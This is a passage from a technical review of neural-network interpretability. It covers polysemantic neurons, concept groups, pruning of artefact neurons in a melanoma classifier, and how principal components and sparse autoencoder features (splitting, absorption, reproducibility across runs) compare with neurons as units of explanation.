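The network resembles the toy model of superposition, but it has at least as many neurons as features. Each training input contains exactly one feature, and a penalty on activations favors representing each feature with few neurons. A feature starts with small random weights on every neuron. Training increases each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty reduces all of them by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink to zero, until a single neuron represents the feature.

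With m neurons, two features have a 1/m chance of starting with their largest weights on the same neuron. The outcome depends on the signs of these weights. If the signs are the same, the features interfere, and at least one of them stops being represented by that neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU at the output removes the interference. There is then no training pressure to separate the features, so the neuron continues to represent both.

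Among n features there are about n²/2 pairs, and half of the collisions involve opposite signs. The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore about

n²/(4m).

For 256 features, the formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256, 16 in a layer of 1,024 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments over this range matched the formula well. The layer would need more than 16,000 neurons, or 64 for every feature, to bring the expected number below one. Removing superposition takes much less width, because it should no longer be necessary once there are as many neurons as features.

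The result depends on features never occurring together. If a dog and an aeroplane shared a neuron with opposite signs, their signals would cancel out in a picture containing both, so training would tend to separate them. A commenter on the post predicted that polysemantic neurons would mostly disappear if features were often active together. The researchers agreed that the assumption matters but replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice.

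The opposite signs also limit what the model can predict about concept groups. The neurons in most image classifiers have no negative activations, so they can't use the opposite sign to store a second feature. The post suggests that such a neuron could still represent two features that never appear in the same context. In networks that do have negative activations, a method that collects only the strongest positive examples would find only one of a neuron's two features, so its groups would wrongly appear to contain single-feature neurons.

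Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) later found shared neurons in networks that evaluate logical formulas. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, they trained a network to decide whether at least one of eight clauses was true, where each clause required four particular inputs to be true. One neuron can detect one clause, using four positive weights and a negative bias that keeps it inactive until all four inputs are true, so eight neurons should be enough. But a trained network with eight neurons was only 78.7 per cent accurate, and just some clauses had clear patterns of weights.

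The researchers then split each neuron into two, divided its incoming weights between them, and removed the smallest weights so that the total didn't grow. After more training, accuracy was 99.4 per cent when the split kept each clause's weights together and 88.7 per cent when the split was random. The original network also received extra training.

A random split helps because two clauses can collide in a neuron only if all eight of their inputs reach it. Halving each neuron's inputs makes this 2⁸ times less likely for any one neuron. The split also doubles the number of neurons, so the expected number of collisions falls by a factor of 2⁷, or 128.

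Kong and colleagues interpret the improvement as relief from superposition, and it was indeed larger when networks had fewer neurons for the same number of clauses. But in the example with eight clauses, a clean solution existed from the start and training didn't find it. This looks more like the chance collisions that Lecomte et al. describe than a strict shortage of neurons, although the mechanism may be different.

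A feature can also occupy several neurons. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, found that small networks trained on logical formulas represent a feature by a code, a set of neurons that all compute it. For example, neurons 4 and 10 might both compute whether inputs 3 and 6 are true, while each also belongs to the codes of other features. A network has many more codes available if they can share neurons. Sixteen neurons can form at most 16 codes without sharing, but 120 two-neuron codes with it. This may be one reason training often produces overlapping codes.

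The neurons in such a code are redundant for one feature but differ in everything else. Grouping them would be correct, and losing one of them might well do little harm to the network's representation of that feature. But keeping only one neuron from the group would damage the other features that the removed neurons help represent.

Labels alone can't show whether neurons are polysemantic because of a shortage of neurons, a chance collision or a rotation of the feature directions. As Shi and colleagues point out, the labels don't show how many features there are or the angles between them. To show that a layer holds more features than neurons, researchers need to recover more features than neurons from its activations, using the same decoder for all of them. For a layer of 512 neurons, this requires labelled examples of at least 513 features. Few users will have those, so the cause often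 remains unknown.

### Tidy groups with different jobs

Neurons grouped under a clear label may not be interchangeable, even if none of them is polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network with six neurons to output the absolute values of three numbers. The network used two neurons for each number x, one computing ReLU(x) and the other ReLU(−x). Labelling neurons by their input would put both in the same group. But one handles positive values and the other negative values, so they are never active together and neither can replace the other.

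In an image classifier, a difference between neurons in the same group, like the one between zebra stripes and boarfish stripes, might become visible only after the network is changed, for example by replacing one of the neurons with another.

A neuron may also contribute to classes that have nothing to do with its label. Dreyer and colleagues traced which classes used particular neurons in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet:

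| What the neuron responds to | Classes for which it was highly relevant |
|---|---|
| Palm trees | Ox, thatch, bell cote, swimming trunks |
| Watermarks | Ox, Lakeland terrier, bulletproof vest, safe |
| Indian people | Ox, butcher shop, scale, rickshaw |

Some of these links make sense given the training pictures. Photographs of oxen often show farmers or palm trees, and some carry a watermark. But the label "watermark" gives no indication that removing the neuron might affect how the network recognizes a terrier.

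Dreyer and colleagues measured relevance but did not remove these neurons, so the harm to other classes is a prediction. The closest observation comes from Bai and colleagues, whose satellite classifier lost most of its accuracy without its "pink or purple" neurons, though nothing in that label suggested such a large effect.

A direct check is to remove the group and list the classes on which the network's performance drops most. If the label doesn't explain the list, the group has functions that its label leaves out. This check needs matched random groups as well, because some classes appear near the top of the list no matter which neurons are removed.

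### When a concept survives the removal of its group

Dreyer and colleagues also tried to remove unwanted concepts from a medical network, a VGG-16 that classified photographs of skin as melanoma or "other". Several of its neurons responded to artefacts, things in the picture that shouldn't influence the diagnosis, such as rulers, blue plasters and reddened skin. The plaster and red-skin neurons contributed strongly to the answer "other", while the ruler neurons were slightly more relevant to melanoma.

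The researchers labelled 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer as artefact neurons and removed them without retraining the network. Accuracy on pictures without artefacts improved slightly. They then pasted rulers and plasters from real photographs into clean ones, or gave the pictures a reddish tint. The pruned network was only a little less sensitive to these changes than the original, and the red tint still cut the pruned network's accuracy on non-melanoma pictures by more than 20 per cent.

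The obvious explanation is that the group was incomplete. The network may have had other ruler, plaster and red-skin neurons that the labelling missed, perhaps because the pictures that activated them most were less clear. Such redundancy outside the group would make any removal based on labels unreliable.

There are other explanations, however. A neuron that mainly detects a legitimate sign of melanoma may also respond to rulers, and the label of such a polysemantic neuron wouldn't mention the artefact. Editing the pictures may also have changed more than the artefact, for example if a pasted plaster covered part of the lesion.

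Missed copies can't easily explain the result for the red tint. The original red-skin neurons supported the answer "other", and copies of them should do the same. Adding red to a non-melanoma picture should then make "other", the correct answer, more likely, but accuracy on these pictures fell. A better explanation may be that the tint also changed the colour of the lesion, and neurons that detect melanoma by colour responded to the change. Missed copies could still account for some of the remaining sensitivity to rulers and plasters.

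Retraining worked much better than pruning. The researchers removed training pictures that contained artefacts and pasted artefacts at random onto others, so that the artefacts no longer helped to predict the diagnosis. This greatly reduced the network's sensitivity to them. But retraining can change every layer, so its success doesn't show which explanation was right.

Comparing how the remaining 472 neurons respond to the same photograph with and without a ruler could show whether the labelling missed any ruler neurons. The comparison would measure how much each neuron's activation changes and how much that change affects the network's answer. If the neurons with the largest effects respond mainly to rulers, the labelling missed them. If they respond mainly to features of the lesion, they are either polysemantic or reacting to damage from the edit. Pasting in a plain grey bar of the same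 size would help distinguish these cases. Removing 40 random neurons would show how much pruning alone changes the network's sensitivity.

### Signs and checks

Several causes can occur in the same layer, and a group can look normal under any of them. For each cause, the table lists the most informative sign and check, and whether anyone has observed the sign.

| Cause | Sign | Check | Evidence |
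|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons share no concepts | Most neurons are alone, or groups change with the threshold or seed | Repeat the grouping with other thresholds, seeds and pictures | Solitary neurons observed; unstable groups predicted |
| Too few neurons for the features | Members have several concepts, and one neuron may join unrelated groups | Try to recover more features than there are neurons | Polysemantic neurons observed in toy models; bridges predicted |
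| Features share neurons by chance | Members have several concepts although the layer has spare neurons | Split the neurons, continue training and see whether they separate | Shared neurons observed in small networks |
| Same concept, different jobs | The group looks tidy, but removing it harms classes that its label doesn't mention | Measure damage by class; replace one member with another | Relevance to unrelated classes observed; harm from removal mostly predicted |
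| The concept is also present outside the group | The network still reacts to the concept after losing the group | Add the concept to a picture and find which remaining neurons respond | Remaining sensitivity observed in the melanoma network; cause unknown |

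## Whether learned features avoid the problem

When neurons don't group well, researchers often describe a layer by directions instead. Because a direction combines many neurons, it can represent a concept that several of them share, or one of the concepts that a polysemantic neuron mixes. The usual choices are principal components and sparse autoencoder features.

### Principal components

PCA can measure redundancy, and its components can also serve as units of explanation. These components are uncorrelated by construction, so they have no linear redundancy. For example, PCA combines five exact copies of a neuron into a single component.

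*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compares components with neurons in AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. It uses two measures of completeness, or how fully a set of units reflects what the network does. The first is the share of a layer's variance that the top units explain. In the first fully connected layer, 42 components explained 80 per cent of the variance, while the same share took 2,782 neurons. The second is the loss of accuracy as units are removed in order of variance, highest first. In most layers, accuracy fell more when components were removed than when neurons were.

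PCA was bound to do better in the first comparison because it finds the directions that explain the most variance, but the size of the gap still shows that the layer has a lot of activation redundancy. The second comparison is harder to interpret because removing 42 components eliminates 80 per cent of the variance, while removing 42 neurons eliminates far less. Removing the components would therefore be expected to do more damage. Removing equal amounts of variance would be fairer.

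To measure interpretability, Dey and colleagues illustrated each unit with a row of pictures ordered from its lowest value to its highest. They showed 22 participants the row in the correct order and shuffled, and asked which version had a coherent transition. On average, participants did better with components in every layer, most clearly in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

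The way the researchers chose the pictures may explain part of this advantage. For each point along a unit, they chose the image patches whose activations across the whole layer were closest to that point. Each of the 42 components explains 1.9 per cent of the variance on average, compared with 0.03 per cent for each of the 2,782 neurons. Moving along one neuron therefore hardly changes which patches are closest, so the row of pictures may show no trend even if the neuron represents a clear concept. The study didn't test the examples that activate a neuron most strongly, which most grouping methods use.

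It is uncertain how far the result generalises. Dey and colleagues limit their recommendation to "networks like AlexNet", and the user study covers only AlexNet. *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation* reports that components with more variance develop earlier in training in ResNet-50, but that doesn't show that people can interpret those components.

For other classifiers, there is better evidence that neurons are not the easiest units to interpret. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested 80 neurons in each of two networks, with 481 participants across three experiments. For each neuron, they took the 300 pictures that activated it most strongly and used them to learn ten directions in its layer. They did this with non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes activations as sums of non-negative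 patterns. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a neuron or direction and nine that didn't, then chose which of two new pictures belonged with the first nine. The researchers matched the subjects of the two sets as closely as they could, so that people couldn't succeed just by recognising a subject such as monkeys. In a ResNet50, participants were right 85.1 per cent of the time for directions and 76.2 per cent for neurons. In a VGG16, the figures were 81.5 and 77.1 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Directions had a real but moderate advantage, and the study didn't include principal components.

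Principal component analysis (PCA) also requires its directions to be at right angles to one another, which the concepts in a network need not be. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) built a bank of 28 edge filters that differed in frequency, orientation and phase. PCA found frequency and phase but missed orientation. Independent component analysis, which doesn't require right angles, found all three.

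PCA is also limited because it ranks directions by variance, not by meaning or importance to the network. Suppose a classifier has one stripe neuron for zebras and one for boarfish, with equal variance and a correlation of 0.95. PCA replaces them with their sum, which has 97.5 per cent of the variance, and their difference, which has 2.5 per cent. Someone who reads only the top components would probably miss the difference component, even if the classifier needs it to tell the animals apart. PCA can thus hide specialists much as a concept group does.

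### How a sparse autoencoder works

PCA can't return more components than a layer has neurons, so it can't give every feature its own direction when a layer represents more features than neurons. A sparse autoencoder can. It is a small network that researchers train on the recorded activations x of one layer. An encoder turns x into a longer list f, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from that list:

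f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x′ = W₂f + b₂

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity:

‖x − x′‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

Each entry of f is a learned feature, and the matching column of W₂ is its direction, usually scaled to length 1. Together, these directions form the dictionary. The penalty keeps most features at zero on any one input. A common variant, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the K largest entries of f.

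In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of different sizes on one 768-dimensional layer of GPT-2 small. The largest dictionary had 98,304 features, of which about 44 were active on an average token. At most 768 directions can be independent, so at least 97,536 of the dictionary's directions are linear combinations of others. The autoencoder can therefore describe the same activation in many ways, and the penalty favours those with little activity.

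This reintroduces redundancy, which now comes from the dictionary itself. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, and use one. If the six original directions are at right angles and equally strong, the larger dictionary reduces the sparsity penalty for a blue square from 2λ to about 1.41λ.

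The network represents blue once, but three of the nine features contain it. Features that share a colour or a shape have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0. A grouping method that follows chains of links would put all nine features in one group if the threshold were below 0.5 and leave them all separate if it were above. Neither result reveals the three colours and three shapes.

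Leask and colleagues tested how much a large dictionary repeats a smaller one by adding features from the larger to the smaller. A feature that improves the reconstruction adds new information, while one that worsens it duplicates information already in the smaller dictionary. A cosine similarity of 0.7 to the nearest existing feature roughly separated the two cases. By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 features in one dictionary were new relative to a dictionary half its size. The other 879 largely overlapped with existing features, though some were more specific.

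The researchers also trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. This autoencoder represented each feature as a sum of about four out of 2,304 broader ones. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, combined broader features for scientists, famous people, German things and words starting with E, among others. This method groups features by meaning and lets each one belong to several groups.

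The groups carry information about their members. Given only descriptions of the broader features, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original feature out of five 73 per cent of the time. But the broader features explained just 55 per cent of the variance in the original directions, so a group's description leaves out much of what distinguishes its members.

### Splitting, absorption and families

Where a small dictionary has one feature for dogs, a larger one may instead have separate features for terriers, hounds and other breeds. Researchers call this feature splitting. In feature absorption, the general dog feature remains but is inactive on some dogs, such as Komondors, because the Komondor feature's direction includes the dog direction. A feature family is a set of features that tend to be active together, such as dog, fur and collar.

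In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested. In one dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S was inactive on "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead, and its direction contained a small component that meant "starts with S". Removing the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, but had no significant effect if the researchers took out the S component first.

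Absorption reduces the penalty without making the reconstruction worse. Chanin and colleagues show this with artificial data in which a general feature is present on 25 per cent of inputs and a specific one on 5 per cent, always together with the general one. If both have strength 1 and perpendicular directions, representing them separately gives an average penalty of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30, in units of λ. With absorption, the general feature is active on only 20 per cent of inputs and the specific one has an activation of √2 on 5 per cent, so the penalty falls to about 0.27. The dictionary in this experiment had exactly as many features as the data, so absorption doesn't require an oversized dictionary. In language models, however, it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries.

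Splitting does little harm to a concept group, since grouping the breed features recovers the general concept. Absorption is a bigger problem because it doesn't show in the strongest examples. All the top examples of the S feature start with S, so a group built around it looks complete, but the model could still identify the first letter of "short" after the whole group was removed. Families cause a different error. A method that groups features by how often they are active together may combine dogs with collars, just as a method that compares the pictures that activate neurons most strongly may combine cars with roads.

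### When a concept needs several features

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of inputs. A feature also defines a set, the inputs that activate it, and a group of features defines the set of inputs that activate all of them. A group separates a concept from the rest of the data if its set is identical to the concept's set.

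With a ReLU, a feature is active on one side of a flat boundary in the space of activations. The conditions for separation depend on convex hulls. The convex hull of a set contains every point in the set and everything between them, like a rubber band stretched around pins. If C is the concept and D is the rest of the data, one feature can separate C exactly when

conv(C) ∩ conv(D) = ∅,

so the two hulls don't meet. Several features together can separate it exactly when

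conv(C) ∩ D = ∅,

so no other data lie inside the concept's hull. To be exact, D and conv(D) here include their boundary points.

For example, suppose the activations are single numbers, a concept has values between 3 and 5, and unrelated inputs have values of 1 and 7. No single threshold isolates the concept, but a feature active above 2 and another active below 6 can do so together. The first is also active at 7 and the second at 1, but only the concept activates both. A copy of either feature would not exclude any more inputs. If an unrelated input had a value of 4, no number of ReLU features could separate the concept from it.

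This makes precise the idea behind NeurFlow, that a group can be informative because its members differ. It also shows that features can need grouping for the same reason as neurons. In an artificial test with one concept surrounded by others, Zhang and colleagues measured how well groups of features matched the concept using F1, which is 1 when a group detects all of the concept's inputs and no others. The best single ReLU feature scored 0.41, and a group of seven scored 0.89. For 13 of 15 concepts in image and text data, the best ReLU score came from using more than one feature.

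The theorems establish which groups can exist, but not which ones training will find. They also don't cover TopK, where the region in which a feature is active depends on the other features' activations. Across both kinds of dictionary, a single TopK feature scored best for 12 of the 15 concepts.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether features form meaningful hierarchies, using 36 dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B. For each feature, they looked for the smallest other feature that was active on at least 70 per cent of the same tokens. They called this upper feature specific if it was active on less than 1 per cent of all tokens. In a held-out test, specific upper features represented a broader category in 70 per cent of cases. "Reuters" and "CNN", for example, came under news media. But 87 per cent of features had an upper feature that wasn't specific. If the test result holds for the remaining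 13 per cent, only about 9 per cent of all features have a meaningful place under a specific category.

Hierarchies based on human categories fared worse. For example, words starting with "st" are a subset of words starting with "s". The researchers checked 58,104 such pairs, and the corresponding features kept the subset relation in only 0.8 per cent of them. In another experiment, with artificial concepts that had no hierarchy, a hierarchy still appeared because of where the concepts lay in space. A hierarchy of features is therefore weak evidence that the network organises concepts the same way.

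The results also suggest that the two concepts involved in absorption may only partly overlap, whereas the usual account is that a specific concept absorbs a general one. Nearly all the absorbing features were active on many words outside the general category. For example, one that took over words starting with "st" was also active on "estanding", which contains those letters but doesn't start with them.

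### Whether different dictionaries agree

Dictionaries trained on the same network and data can also differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if the two features' encoder weights had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder weights did too. Two dictionaries of about 33,000 features for Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent of them. Two of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent.

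Agreement between runs was lower for larger dictionaries and increased with longer training. Many of the unshared features had good explanations, so a good explanation doesn't show that a feature would reappear in another run.

Newer results are more favourable for the features that matter most. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few fell in between. The average is higher than the earlier figures but doesn't contradict them, because the model, layer and dictionary size were different.

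The unstable features had little effect on the model. Removing them did much less damage than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for their lower activity. Descriptions of the unstable features mentioned word fragments more often, and phrases less often, than descriptions of the stable ones.

Although the individual unstable features differed from run to run, together they covered similar directions, so they weren't just noise. Suppose one dictionary describes a three-dimensional region with three features at right angles, and another has a feature midway between all three. That feature lies in the same region, but its cosine similarity to each of the three is 0.58, so it matches none of them at a threshold of 0.7. Groups of features may therefore be more reproducible than individual features.

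### Features or neurons

Features are better than neurons for finding out what a polysemantic layer represents, because they can separate concepts that share neurons, and the stable ones account for most of what a dictionary captures. But they are a poor way to measure how redundant a network is, because the number of similar features depends on the size of the dictionary, whereas the neurons are the same whichever tool one uses to study them.

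Neurons may also be easier to understand than they seem. Zhang and colleagues report Cammarata's (2026) argument that many apparently polysemantic neurons detect one coherent pattern. On this view, the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a shape they share. Olah and colleagues had looked for a common theme in what that neuron responds to and found none. If Cammarata is right, some neurons could be understood through better descriptions, without replacing them with features.

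Most of the causal tests for groups of neurons also work on features without modification. Researchers can remove features one at a time, in pairs or as a group, as Kendiukhov did with Geneformer, and measure the damage for each class. They can also replace one feature's activation with a rescaled copy of another's. But a dictionary never reproduces a layer's activations perfectly, and leaving out the part it misses can also cause damage. Chanin and colleagues avoid this by adding the reconstruction error back before they remove any features.

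Other tests need adjustment. Random control groups should match the tested group in how often their features are active, because this frequency varies a lot. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, stable features were active on 0.44 per cent of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18 per cent. Nearest-neighbour redundancy scores need equal-sized samples when dictionaries differ in size, as they do when layers differ in width.

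The random rotation test isn't useful for autoencoder features or principal components. Refitting PCA to a layer's rotated activations returns the same components in rotated form, and the rotation doesn't change the autoencoder's training objective either. Finding equally convincing groups after a rotation therefore wouldn't count against either method.

A better control is a dictionary trained on a network with random weights. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Heap and colleagues (2025) showed that such dictionaries can produce features with plausible automatic explanations. If the groups from a trained network don't look more convincing than those from a random one, they are weak evidence of what the network learned. Features also need a test that neurons don't, which is to retrain the dictionary with other seeds and sizes, group the features each time, and check whether the new groups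 cover the same directions.
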